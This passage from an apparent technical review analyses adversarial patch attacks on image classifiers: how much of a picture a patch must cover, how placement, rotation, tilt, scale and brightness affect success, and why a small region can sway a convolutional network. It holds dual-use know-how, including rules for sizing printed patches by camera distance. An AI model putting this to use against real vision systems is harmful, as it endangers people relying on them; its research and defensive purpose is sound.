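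Without a frame, the ResNet-50 under attack classified 76.1% of the test pictures correctly. A frame one pixel wide reduced this to 10.5%, and a frame two pixels wide to 0.4%. Żołna and colleagues also tested black frames and frames of random noise as controls. Accuracy stayed above 72% with the black frames and above 67% with the noise frames at every width tried, so the mere presence of a border does not explain the drop. Targeted frames worked just as well. Frames four pixels wide, which cover a little under 7% of the enlarged picture, made the classifier give the target class for 99.7% of pictures on average across eight targets, and for at least 99.1% with each target.

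Żołna and colleagues compare the one-pixel frame with LaVAN, since both cover just under 2% of the picture, and conclude that frames probably do better. The frame cut accuracy from 76.1% to 10.5%, so the network now misclassified at least 86% of the pictures it had classified correctly, against 78.9% for LaVAN's image-domain patches. However, the comparison favors the frame, because it was optimized to cause any error at all, while LaVAN's patches aimed at particular classes. The frame also enlarged the picture from 224 to 226 pixels across, which not every classifier accepts. When Żołna and colleagues shrank the picture first so that the framed version kept the standard size, accuracy fell only to 33.9%, a misclassification rate of roughly 56%. With a four-pixel frame, accuracy was 0.1% either way.

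The frame's advantage is therefore clear only when the frame is a few pixels wide. It also depends on control over the image file. A patch can sit almost anywhere in a scene, but a frame has to line up with the edges of the picture, which is hard to do when someone else controls the camera.

### Invisible patches for single pictures

Some recent attacks give up universality to make the patch hard to see. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) fits the position and colours of a patch to each picture. The attack is targeted and white-box, and takes about 19 seconds per picture on a fast graphics processor.

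The program first looks for a place that matters to the classifier but where people are unlikely to notice changes, such as a busy texture. It scores every possible position, with high scores where an attribution map shows a strong influence on the correct class and neighbouring pixels vary a lot. The patch starts as a copy of the original pixels at the chosen position. Its loss raises the target class and lowers the correct one, much as LaVAN's does, and also penalises visible changes. Each update scales a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its basic colour.

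With patches of 84 by 84 pixels on 224 by 224 ImageNet pictures, the target success rate was 99.1% to 99.6% on four networks, two of them transformers. Dutta and Zhang also tested LaVAN and the patch of Brown and colleagues at the same size, and both succeeded at least 93.6% of the time on every network. The main advantage of the new patches was that they were harder to notice. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people, all with a background in machine learning, pairs of clean and altered pictures and asked which was adversarial. The participants identified the new patches 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for patches from a simpler method that limits each colour value to a change of 16 levels out of 255.

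These patches are large, though, covering 14% of the image. A larger area lets the program spread the changes more thinly, and Dutta and Zhang found that smaller patches were easier to see and less effective. At 2% coverage, the same as LaVAN's, the target success rate on one of the transformers was 72.2%. The attacker also needs the exact picture in advance, so the method suits someone who edits image files before submitting them. It is much less useful to someone who wants to leave a sticker where other people will photograph it.

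## How much of the image a patch must cover

Successful patches in the literature cover from about 0.2% to about 35% of the image. There is no single minimum because the experiments test different kinds of attack. A patch may have to work on one photograph or on any photograph, and it may have to produce a chosen class or just an error. The attacker may or may not have the network's weights, be able to choose the patch's position, or need to disguise the patch. A claim that "2% of the image" is enough means little without those conditions and a success rate.

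Papers usually give sizes in pixels, so the coverage has to be worked out. For a square patch on a square picture it is

coverage = (patch side / picture side)²

A 50 by 50 patch on a 224 by 224 image replaces 2,500 of 50,176 pixels, or 4.98%. A 25 by 25 patch covers 1.25%, and a 10 by 10 patch covers 0.2%. Halving the side length quarters the area, so comparing patches by side length understates the difference in coverage.

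### Published results side by side

Karmon and colleagues estimated the best-known figures for the toaster patch from the published curves. They estimated that a white-box patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, and that a disguised patch must cover about 35% to do the same.

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, attacked one photograph at a time using only the network's scores. Their program pastes on small squares cut from a library of 30 texture images per ImageNet class, and learns by trial and error which texture to use and where to put it. It adds squares until the label changes or it reaches a limit. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, trained a network to turn an ordinary image into a patch that still resembles the original. They placed the patch at the peak of an attribution map, a heatmap meant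 to show which regions matter most to a prediction.

| Source | Coverage | Conditions | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, as read by Karmon and colleagues | about 10% | universal, white-box, random position | target class | about 90% |
| Brown and colleagues, as read by Karmon and colleagues | about 35% | universal, white-box, disguised | target class | about 90% |
| Karmon and colleagues | 2.0% | universal, white-box, displayable colours, corner | target class | 74.1% |
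| Karmon and colleagues | 2.0% | universal, white-box, displayable colours, corner | target class with at least 90% confidence | 28.3% |
| Pintor and colleagues | 5.0% | universal, networks used in fitting, varied position | target class | 26% to 61% |
| Pintor and colleagues | 5.0% | universal, ordinary networks not used in fitting, varied position | target class | 2% to 11% |
| Croce and colleagues | 5.0% | universal, scores only, random position | target class | 70.8% |
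| Croce and colleagues | 5.0% | universal, fitted to a different network, random position | target class | 1.3% to 3.3% |
| Croce and colleagues | 3.2% | one picture, white-box, chosen position | target class | 99.4% |
| Croce and colleagues | 3.2% | one picture, scores only, chosen position | target class | 72.7% |
| Croce and colleagues | 0.8% | one picture, white-box, chosen position | any wrong class | 98.3% |
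| Yang and colleagues | 7.8% on average | one picture, scores only, chosen positions | target class | 97.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3.1% on average | one picture, scores only, chosen positions | any wrong class | over 99% |
| Kazoom and colleagues | 2.0% | disguised, position from heatmap | target class | 93.8% |
| Kazoom and colleagues | 2.0% | disguised, random position | target class | 2.2% |

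Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers, because papers use different networks, target classes and optimization methods. For example, Kazoom and colleagues also tested the method of Brown and colleagues at 8.2% coverage and report a target success rate of 11.3%, far below the 90% reported at 10% coverage.

Croce and colleagues attacked a VGG network with white-box access, one picture at a time. A 20 by 20 patch caused some error in 98.3% of cases, and a 40 by 40 patch produced a chosen class in 99.4%. Forcing a chosen class therefore took up to four times the area for about the same success rate. On a ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues needed about two and a half times the area to force a chosen class.

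Access to the network mattered even more. At 5% coverage, universal patches that Croce and colleagues optimized by querying the VGG network succeeded about 71% of the time. Patches of the same size that they optimized on a ResNet succeeded against the VGG at most 3.3% of the time. The black-box curve of Brown and colleagues suggests that a larger patch can partly make up for the lack of access, but Yang and colleagues read that curve as showing no high success rate below 10% coverage.

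Disguised patches also have to cover more of the image. According to Karmon and colleagues, the tie-dye pattern raised the required coverage by a factor of about three and a half. Kazoom and colleagues report almost no such increase, but their comparison may be unreliable. When they trained their generator only to produce the target class, it succeeded about 72% of the time, and when they also required the patch to resemble an ordinary image, it succeeded almost always. An extra requirement can't improve the best possible attack, so the undisguised version was probably poorly optimized.

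The required coverage also depends on the success rate the attacker will accept. Kazoom and colleagues varied the size of their heatmap-placed patches on a ResNet:

| Patch side | Coverage | Any wrong class | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.13% | 19.3% | 5.5% |
| 16 pixels | 0.51% | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 128 pixels | 32.7% | 100% | 100% |

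On these figures, most of the gain comes below 2% coverage, and going from 94% to nearly 100% takes four times the area. In the column for any wrong class, Kazoom and colleagues presumably counted only pictures that the network had labeled correctly without a patch. The paper defines that column as the share of all pictures that receive an incorrect label, but its ResNet-50 already mislabels about 25% of pictures without a patch, so 19.3% is impossible under that definition.

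*Attacks on multimodal models* (2024) reports that success rises more slowly with patch size for models that handle both pictures and text. On the models they were trained for, patches 32 pixels wide succeeded about 40% of the time, and patches 64 pixels wide succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. When the target only had to be among the five highest-ranked labels, the success rate was about 90% in almost all cases. The smaller patch may therefore be enough against a system that shows its users several suggestions.

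Even with the same attack and patch size, success rates vary by target class. On pictures of bananas, Karmon and colleagues' patches covering 2% of the image succeeded 98% of the time when the target was "baseball" and 6% when it was "volcano".

### Hiding the object or adding a pattern

A patch causes some errors by hiding part of the image, as any object of the same size would, rather than through its pattern.

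Pintor and colleagues ran the largest test of this. They made the ImageNet-Patch dataset so that others could test a classifier against patches without the computation needed to optimize new ones. It consists of the ten 50-pixel patches already described. They fitted each patch to AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet using only 20 photographs. The targets are soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular phone. During training they shifted the patch by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction, so an upright patch always stayed at least 19 pixels from the edge of the image.

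They then pasted every patch onto the same 5,000 test photographs at random angles and positions, which made 50,000 patched pictures, and ran 127 networks on them, including the three they had used for training. These are some of the results, averaged over the ten patches:

| Network | Used to make the patches | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
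| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| AlexNet | yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| Inception-v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| A network trained on far more pictures | no | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

In the control with random patches, a network's accuracy was close to a linear function of its accuracy without a patch. With optimized patches the fit was looser, and some networks did much better or worse than their accuracy without a patch would suggest. The clearest exceptions were networks trained to resist small perturbations, which kept more of their accuracy than the trend predicted.

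ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet both classify 69.7% of the pictures correctly without a patch, so random patches should lower their accuracy by about the same amount. With the optimized patches, accuracy fell to 28.9% for ResNet-18 and 46.9% for GoogLeNet. The patches were the same size and followed the same placement rule for both networks, so hiding the object can hardly explain the 18-point gap. The likely cause is that Pintor and colleagues had fitted the pattern to ResNet-18 and not to GoogLeNet. The estimate is rough, because two networks with equal accuracy may still lose different amounts of accuracy when a patch hides the object.

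The network in the last row of the table lost 6.4 points of accuracy, including any loss caused by the patch's pattern, which suggests that covering 5% of an image at a random place does little harm to a good network. Other ways of improving a network were less dependable. Pintor and colleagues tested networks trained with data augmentation, that is, on artificially altered images. One network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 63.2%, and another's fell from 56.6% to 19.1%.

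Covering part of an image does much more damage when the attacker can choose which part. Yang and colleagues tested their attack with three plain grey rectangles, whose shapes and positions a program chose separately for each photograph. The rectangles covered 6.6% of the picture on average and reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 72.8% to zero. Average coverage fell to 5.4% when the program also chose the colours, and to 3.1% with textures. Plain grey rectangles are therefore enough to cause errors, but textured patches need only about half the area.

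Plain rectangles were much worse at producing a chosen class. Even when coloured rectangles covered 18.5% of the picture on average, the ResNet-50 gave the target class for only 25.9% of photographs. Yang and colleagues say this is because a plain patch can only remove information, and a targeted attack has to add some. That is slightly too strong, since a coloured rectangle adds a colour and some edges, which may be why the attack worked a quarter of the time. But covering part of the image is very unlikely to explain a high target success rate by itself.

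### PatchMap: every size at every position

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved patches from ImageNet-Patch across each photograph two pixels at a time and recorded the label and confidence that a standard ResNet-50 gave at every position. They used patches of 50 by 50, 25 by 25 and 10 by 10 pixels, without rotation, and called the resulting dataset PatchMap.

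The preprint describes the experiment as covering all ten patches and all 50,000 validation photographs, which would take about 19 billion runs of the network, but it reports little more than 100 million. According to the later journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), the sweep used 2,000 photographs and two patches, "plate" and "electric guitar". With three sizes and a grid of 112 by 112 positions, that makes about 150 million runs, or roughly 118 million excluding positions where the patch would extend past the frame.

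The headline results are the shares of photographs, among those the network had right before, for which at least one position caused an error. The table sets them beside the misclassification rates for random positions on the same type of network:

| Patch side | Coverage | Plate, best position for the attacker | Guitar, best position for the attacker | Plate, random position | Guitar, random position |
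|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 4.98% | 84% | 94% | 39% | 32% |
| 25 pixels | 1.25% | 79% | 82% | 19% | 19% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% | not reported | not reported |

In the best-position results, a photograph counts as fooled if the network gives any wrong class at even one grid position. This greatly favors the attacker, because a 50 by 50 patch fits into the frame at 7,744 positions and a 10 by 10 patch at 11,664. By this measure, size matters little. The plate patch's area shrinks by 96% from the top row to the bottom row, but its success falls only from 84% to 69%.

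If each of the 7,744 positions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an error, independently of the others, more than 99.9% of photographs would count as fooled, even though a patch at a random position would almost never work. Real positions are not independent, because shifting a patch by two pixels barely changes the picture, so the success rate is inflated by less than this. The inflation still helps explain the gap between 79% and 19% for the 25-pixel plate patch.

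Kimhi and colleagues also chose these two patches because they had the highest best-position scores of the ten in a trial on 50 photographs, so the other eight would probably do worse. The smaller patches are shrunken copies, and reducing a patch from 50 pixels wide to 10 merges each block of 25 pixels into one, which must destroy much of the fine pattern. The best-position results have no plain or random patch for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 69% comes from what remains of the pattern. Some of it may come from hiding a crucial detail, and some from photographs so close to a class boundary that almost any change would alter the label.

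The same applies to confidence. At the most damaging position, the plate patch lowered the network's probability for the correct class by an average of 0.62 at 50 pixels, 0.60 at 25 pixels and 0.45 at 10 pixels. These figures are again the worst of thousands of trials.

When the patch was placed at random positions, cutting the plate patch's area to a quarter reduced its misclassification rate from 39% to 19% on ResNet-50 and from 57% to 22% on ResNet-18. These figures are more useful for judging a sticker that someone leaves in a scene without knowing where it will appear in the photograph.

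PatchMap overstates one patch's coverage by a factor of ten. Kimhi and colleagues say a 10 by 10 pixel patch covers "barely 2%" of the image, and the journal version repeats this, but the correct figure is 0.2%. A patch covering 2% would be about 32 pixels wide. They report that the 10 by 10 patch fooled ResNet-18 on 27% of photographs when another program located the object to choose the patch's position. That rate is remarkable for a patch covering 0.2% of the image, though it would be unsurprising at 2%. The 27% is uncertain, because the patch sizes they list for that experiment are 5, 15, 25 and 50 pixels, not 10.

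### From coverage to metres

For a printed patch, coverage depends on the camera and the distance as well as the sheet of paper. A camera with a field of view of angle θ sees a strip of width 2d·tan(θ/2) at distance d. If the picture is square and a square patch faces the camera directly, the patch must have width

w = 2d·tan(θ/2)·√coverage

With a 60 degree field of view, a patch must be about 0.37 times as wide as its distance from the camera to cover 10% of the image, and about 0.16 times as wide to cover 2%. These ratios are the square root of the coverage multiplied by 2·tan(30°), which is about 1.15.

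| Coverage | Width at 1 m | Width at 5 m | Width at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m |
| 5% | 0.26 m | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |
| 10% | 0.37 m | 1.8 m | 3.7 m |
| 35% | 0.68 m | 3.4 m | 6.8 m |

A patch 21 cm wide, the width of an A4 sheet, covers at least 10% of the image only within about 58 cm of such a camera, and at least 2% only within about 1.3 m. Those distances are practical for a sticker next to a banana on a table, but the same coverage from across a street would take a patch closer to the size of a billboard. Doubling the distance cuts the coverage to a quarter, so a patch that works well at one metre may be far too small at two.

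A narrower field of view helps the attacker. At 30 degrees, a patch needs to be only about 0.17 times as wide as its distance from the camera to cover 10% of the image. Cropping has a similar effect. If a system crops the image to a road sign before classifying it, coverage is a share of the crop and no longer depends directly on distance. In a crop that shows an area 75 cm across, a 24 cm sticker covers 10% whether the camera is 5 or 50 metres away, although at 50 metres the camera may record too few pixels to preserve the pattern.

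## Where the patch sits, and changes of angle and scale

Someone who leaves a sticker in a scene has little control over its position, angle or size in a photograph. LaVAN's single-image noise would be useless to that person, because it stopped working when Karmon and colleagues moved it by one pixel.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, measured the same effect with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each fitted to one picture and one position. The patches made a ResNet-50 misclassify 30.6% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Shifting the patches by one pixel reduced the rate to below 0.1%.

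Part of the reason may be that a convolutional network works on a grid. ResNet-50's first filters move two pixels at a time, so a one-pixel shift changes how they line up with the pattern. But the grid can't be the whole explanation. The network's layers shrink the picture by a factor of 32 overall, so a 32-pixel shift brings the pattern back into line with every layer, yet the shifted squares fooled ResNet-50 on less than 0.5% of the pictures. The noise apparently also depends on the pixels around it.

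The grid matters more in vision transformers, which cut the picture into squares before processing it. Gu and colleagues tested a small transformer, DeiT-tiny, whose squares are also 16 pixels wide. Their noise fooled the model on 63.3% of pictures when it was in its original position, and on about 2% when it was shifted by one pixel. Shifting the noise by exactly 16 pixels, which lined it up with the next square, gave a rate of about 29%.

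### Training in random positions

Universal training avoids this dependence by pasting the patch in a new random position at every step. A colour change that helps only next to one edge, or only at one alignment with the filters, may raise the target score in one step and lower it in the next. Over many steps, such changes tend to cancel out, while changes that help almost everywhere add up.

Karmon and colleagues moved each of their 14 universal network-domain patches across 100 unseen photographs, two pixels at a time. On average, the classifier gave the target class a probability of at least 90% in 83% of the positions, and no longer predicted the original class in 97%. With the "volcano" patch on a photograph of a gondola, the probability of "gondola" was close to zero at almost every position.

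These patches used pixel values that no camera can produce, and Karmon and colleagues do not report the same test across positions for patches with displayable colours. In some of the tested positions, the patch covers the main object, which may partly explain why the success rate was higher than in the bottom right corner.

Patches in corners may also work less well because pixels there influence fewer of a network's units. Gu and colleagues suggest this explanation for their finding that patches fooled ResNets most often near the centre of the picture, even in photographs whose main object was in a corner. Patches fooled the transformers about equally often in every position.

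Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, made universal patches that work on transformers without lining up with the grid. Shao trained a small generator network to produce the patch, pasting it at random positions during training. Against ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, the target success rate was 6.7% when the patch covered 4.6% of the image, 69.6% at 8.2% and 97.1% at 12.8%. Shao credits the generator, but the random positions may explain much of the success, because earlier attacks on transformers had kept the patch aligned with the grid.

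### Letting a segmentation model choose the spot

A patch that works in most positions may work better in some than in others. Kimhi and colleagues chose the position with a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as background or as part of some kind of object. For each pixel, they took the model's probability that it was not background. They then slid a patch-sized window over the picture and put the patch where the sum of these probabilities was largest. This method needs no access to the classifier under attack.

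They compared it with random placement and with a "fixed" rule that picks the best of four preset offsets from the centre. These are the misclassification rates for the 50 by 50 pixel "plate" patch:

| Network | Random | Fixed | Chosen by segmentation | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% | 7 points |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% | 6 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% | 7 points |
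| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% | 6 points |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations | 36% | 31% | 39% | 3 points |

The paper reports average gains of 8 points over random placement and 13 over fixed placement. Its table supports the second figure for the four standard networks, but their average gain over random placement is only 6.5 points. Two other patches of the same size, "electric guitar" and "typewriter keyboard", gained only 4 or 5 points on standard networks, and their 25-pixel versions gained 2 or 3.

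The fixed rule is also a weak baseline, and random placement is a more useful comparison. The rule did worse than random placement on all five networks, so its four preset offsets were probably all poor positions.

Segmentation also finds only some of the vulnerable positions. The plate patch fooled ResNet-50 on 84% of photographs at the best of thousands of positions, compared with 46% at the position the segmentation model chose. In Kimhi and colleagues' examples, the most damaging positions are mostly on the object, but many other positions on the object do little damage.

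Kazoom and colleagues used a heatmap computed from the classifier to choose where to place the patch. On German traffic signs, placing the patch at the heatmap's peak worked better than random placement, while placing it in the centre gave mixed results.

### How much of the gain comes from covering the object

Kimhi and colleagues chose their rule because a patch that hides the most important pixels should harm the classifier. They count any wrong label as a success, so their gain of 6 to 7 points could come from hiding the object, from the pattern working better in those positions, or from both.

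An experiment could separate the two effects by using a pixel-shuffled copy of the plate patch as a control, pasted on the same photographs in the same positions. The copy would have the same colours and hide the same area, but it would lack the pattern. Suppose it caused errors on 8% of photographs in random positions and on 13% in the positions chosen by segmentation. Hiding the object would then account for roughly 5 of the 7 points on ResNet-50, and the pattern for the other 2. If the copy caused errors equally often in both kinds of position, the whole gain would come from the pattern. The split is approximate, because some photographs would be misclassified for either reason.

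Counting how often the classifier outputs "plate" would take less work, but it would not replace the control. Hiding a banana lowers the "banana" logit, so the "plate" logit doesn't have to rise as far to become the highest. The target success rate can therefore go up even if the pattern has the same effect in both positions.

### Optimizing position and content together

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, let the attack choose the position while it is still working on the pattern. The gradient shows how to recolour the patch but not where to move it, so their program tries out small moves:

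1. Paste a random pattern in a random position outside the central 10 by 10 pixels.
2. Change the patch's colours in the direction that increases the network's error.
3. Shift the patch two pixels up, down, left and right in turn, and run the network on each version.
4. Keep the shift that increases the error most, or leave the patch where it is if none does.
5. Repeat from step 2 for 100 or 1,000 rounds, then start again from other random positions.

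Each round takes five runs of the network instead of one. A cheaper version tries a single random direction and takes two.

Rao and colleagues fitted a separate 8 by 8 pixel patch to each 32 by 32 pixel picture, covering 6.25% of it. They counted any wrong class as a success and included the few pictures that the network misclassified without a patch. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an error rate of 99.9% with the patch fixed near a corner, so a better position could hardly help. On German traffic signs, the error rate was 12.5% with that fixed position, 95.4% with random positions and 98.8% with optimized ones.

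The large gap between fixed and random positions is partly due to how Rao and colleagues counted successes. They made 33 attempts on each picture and counted it as misclassified if any attempt succeeded. With random placement, each attempt starts at a different position, so the attack is a crude search for a good position.

Optimizing the patch's position helped more against a network trained on traffic signs with randomly coloured squares pasted over them. Its error rate rose from 69.2% with random positions to 79.9% with optimized ones. Because the network was trained on partly hidden signs, hiding part of the sign probably explains fewer of its errors. This suggests that a good position also makes the patch's pattern more effective.

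However, the attacker needs the picture in advance, as in the single-image attacks by Croce and colleagues and by Dutta and Zhang. An attacker with a finished universal patch can still choose a good spot for it, but can't adapt the pattern to that spot.

### Training for one condition or for many

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) optimized patches for 100 target classes on a ResNet-50. They restricted the range of positions, angles or sizes during training, then tested the patches inside and outside that range to see what happens when conditions in use differ from those in training.

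For position, they measured how strongly each part of a photograph influences the network's score for the correct class. They trained and tested patches in the most influential places, in the least influential places and at random. These are the average target success rates for 15 target classes of middling difficulty:

| Position in training | Tested in most influential places | Tested at random | Tested in least influential places |
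|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential places | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least influential places | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

A patch trained in the least influential places, which are often background, beats the randomly trained patch by 12 points in those places but loses to it by 19 points in random positions. If an attacker expects the patch to land in either a least influential or a most influential place, the specialized patch is the better choice only if it lands in a least influential place at least 59% of the time. Training in the most influential places has no such advantage, since the randomly trained patch did slightly better even there.

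For the randomly trained patches in this table, testing in influential places rather than random ones gained 5.6 points. This gain is probably real, because it is more than three standard errors, judging by the spread between target classes. It was about 1 point for the 15 easiest classes and 8 points for the 15 hardest. Fendley and colleagues, however, describe the gain from testing in influential places as not statistically significant and conclude that an attacker can use random positions.

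Training a patch for several conditions can weaken it in each of them, and a two-pixel patch shows why. Let the pixels have values a and b between −1 and 1, and suppose the upright patch raises the target logit by 3a − b. Turning the patch upside down swaps the pixels, so the increase becomes 3b − a.

| Patch | Increase when upright | Increase when upside down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained upright only: a = 1, b = −1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
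| Trained both ways: a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best value for b is −1 in one orientation and 1 in the other, but the patch can have only one value. Suppose the target class needs an increase of 1 to win on 80% of photographs and an increase of 3 on the rest. The patch trained upright succeeds on every photograph when it is upright and on none when it is upside down. The patch trained both ways succeeds on 80% in either orientation. An attacker does better with the upright-only patch only if it will be upright more than 80% of the time.

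Fendley and colleagues found the same pattern in real patches, even though these have thousands of pixels and can therefore more easily work at several orientations at once. Patches trained on a wider range of angles had a lower peak success rate but a higher average. They suggest that different parts of the patch compete when training averages over many angles.

### Rotation and tilt in numbers

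Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, followed this up with 15 target classes in three groups, again on a ResNet-50. They rotated each patch through a full circle and averaged its target success rate over all the angles:

| Angles in training | Five easy classes | Five middling classes | Five hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright only | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Up to 45° either way | 49% | 35% | 4% |
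| Up to 90° either way | 65% | 50% | 2% |
| All angles | 81% | 49% | 2% |

Patches trained only upright for easy and middling classes succeeded almost every time at 0°, but their success rate dropped as soon as Lennon and colleagues rotated them. For the middling classes, patches trained at all angles succeeded roughly 40% to 80% of the time at any angle. An attacker who can keep a patch for one of these classes upright therefore lowers its success rate by some 20 to 60 percentage points by training it for every rotation.

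Some of that loss may come from too little training, because every patch had the same 200 training steps and a patch that must work at every angle is harder to train. For the hard classes, no range of angles helped much.

Tilting a patch away from the camera sets a stricter limit, because the patch looks half as wide at 60° and about a third as wide at 70°. The success rate fell steeply at around 60° and was almost zero by 70°, even for patches trained on tilts of up to 60°. For the easy classes, this training raised the average success rate over all tilts from 34% to 52%. A patch that always worked up to 60° and never beyond it would average 67%, so there was not much left to gain. When Lennon and colleagues combined tilt with rotation, each had much the same effect as it had alone.

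### Size and brightness

Training at several distances also helps. Lennon and colleagues simulated distances in arbitrary units and tested each patch over a range of 10 units. For the easy classes, the average success rate was 31% for patches trained only at distance 7 and 67% for patches trained at distances from 4 to 10. Even within the training range, patches worked better when they appeared larger.

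Fendley and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when the patch was less than 30% as wide as the picture, or 9% of its area. Patches trained at large sizes and then shrunk worked better than patches trained at small sizes and then enlarged. The researchers think a high-resolution patch relies less on individual pixels, so more of its pattern survives shrinking.

An attacker can also enlarge a finished patch without retraining it. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, stretched a patch from 70 to 112 pixels wide on 224-pixel pictures, which increased its coverage from 9.8% to 25%. The target success rate on a ResNet-50 rose from 74.2% to 88.4%. Patches trained at the larger size did better still.

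The same experiments tested changes in colour and sharpness. Adding the same amount to every colour value barely changed the success rate of an ordinary patch, from 89.4% to 90.8%, while a slight blur cut it to 47.8%. But an ordinary patch already uses nearly the full range of colour values, so Shao can't have shifted it far without pushing some values past the limit. A patch trained to use only 35% of the brightness range leaves more room for a shift. Its success rate also changed little after the colour shift, from 89.5% to 87.9%, but fell to 22.7% after the blur.

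The pattern of differences between neighbouring pixels therefore seems to matter much more than the overall colour. Adding a constant leaves those differences unchanged, but dimmer light makes them smaller, so the test doesn't show that a patch works equally well in poor light. Very bright light can erase them. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that, in tests on an object detector, a printed patch lost its effect once the camera overexposed the picture.

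## How a small region overrides a convolutional network's prediction

Karmon and colleagues' universal patches changed only 2% of each picture and still produced the target class in most of them. Explaining this requires knowing how far a patch's influence spreads through the convolutional layers and how the network turns the 49 positions of its last feature map into a single prediction. Below, "cell" means one of these positions together with its feature vector.

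### How far the influence spreads

The receptive field of a cell is the region of the picture whose pixels can affect its feature vector. Its size follows from the network's design. A 3 by 3 filter takes in one more position on each side, so it widens the field by twice the distance between neighbouring positions, measured in pixels of the original picture. In ResNet-50 as He and colleagues designed it, the first filters and the pooling step after them produce a field 11 pixels wide. The later layers enlarge it as follows:

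| Grid | Distance between positions | Layers with 3 by 3 filters | Added width | Receptive field so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 by 56 | 4 pixels | 3 | 24 pixels | 35 pixels |
| 28 by 28 | 8 pixels | 4 | 64 pixels | 99 pixels |
| 14 by 14 | 16 pixels | 6 | 192 pixels | 291 pixels |
| 7 by 7 | 32 pixels | 3 | 192 pixels | 483 pixels |

The total matches the receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels that *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives for this network. A field of that size extends 241 pixels from its centre in each direction, and the picture is only 224 pixels wide, so any pixel can in principle affect all 49 cells.

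In practice, distant pixels have little effect on a cell's value. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. They call the region where this influence is not negligible the effective receptive field, to distinguish it from the theoretical receptive field in the table.

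Central pixels matter more because more paths lead from them to the cell. For example, a network might process a single row of pixels with two layers of filters, each three pixels wide with all weights equal to 1. The five pixels in the field then have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the cell. With three layers, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. With ten layers, the middle pixel has 8,953 paths and the pixel at each end has one.

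As layers are added, these numbers approach a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers with filters k pixels wide and equal weights, its standard deviation is

√(n·(k² − 1)/12)

The effective field therefore grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows linearly. Going from 10 to 40 layers of width 3 enlarges the theoretical field from 21 to 81 pixels, but the effective field's standard deviation rises only from 2.6 to 5.2 pixels.

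The proof covers simplified networks that have no nonlinear steps and use the same non-negative weights in every layer. Luo and colleagues obtained a similar result for the variance of the gradient when the weights are random. In simulated networks, the effective field grew with depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. In real networks, layers that shrink the grid enlarge the effective field, while skip connections, which ResNets use throughout to carry a layer's input past it unchanged, make it smaller.

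*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured an effective radius of 71 pixels for a trained ResNet-50, a little over two cells of the last feature map. A patch can therefore greatly change the cells around it but has much less effect on distant cells.

### Local logits

With h₁ to h₄₉ for the feature vectors, w_k for the weights of class k and b_k for a constant, ResNet-50's logit for the class is

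z_k = w_k·(h₁ + … + h₄₉)/49 + b_k

Multiplying an average by fixed weights gives the same result as multiplying each vector by the weights and then averaging. The formula can therefore be rewritten as

z_k = [(w_k·h₁ + b_k) + … + (w_k·h₄₉ + b_k)]/49

Each term in round brackets is the logit that class k would get if the network classified one cell alone. Xiang and colleagues call these terms local logits. The logit for the whole image is the average of the local logits.

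Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a family of networks, BagNets, around this fact in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Each BagNet cell depends on only a small square of the image, so its local logits show how much that square contributes to the prediction. ResNet-50's local logits are calculated the same way, but they show each square's contribution less precisely because the cells' receptive fields overlap.

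The local logits of an ordinary photograph often favour the wrong class, even on the main object. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, computed them for a ResNet-50 that labelled 80.3% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. Only 33.7% of the cells that overlapped the main object ranked the correct class first, although at least one of them did so in 94.3% of the photographs. The other cells presumably favour many different classes, so their errors largely cancel in the average, while the correct class gets some support from most of the object.

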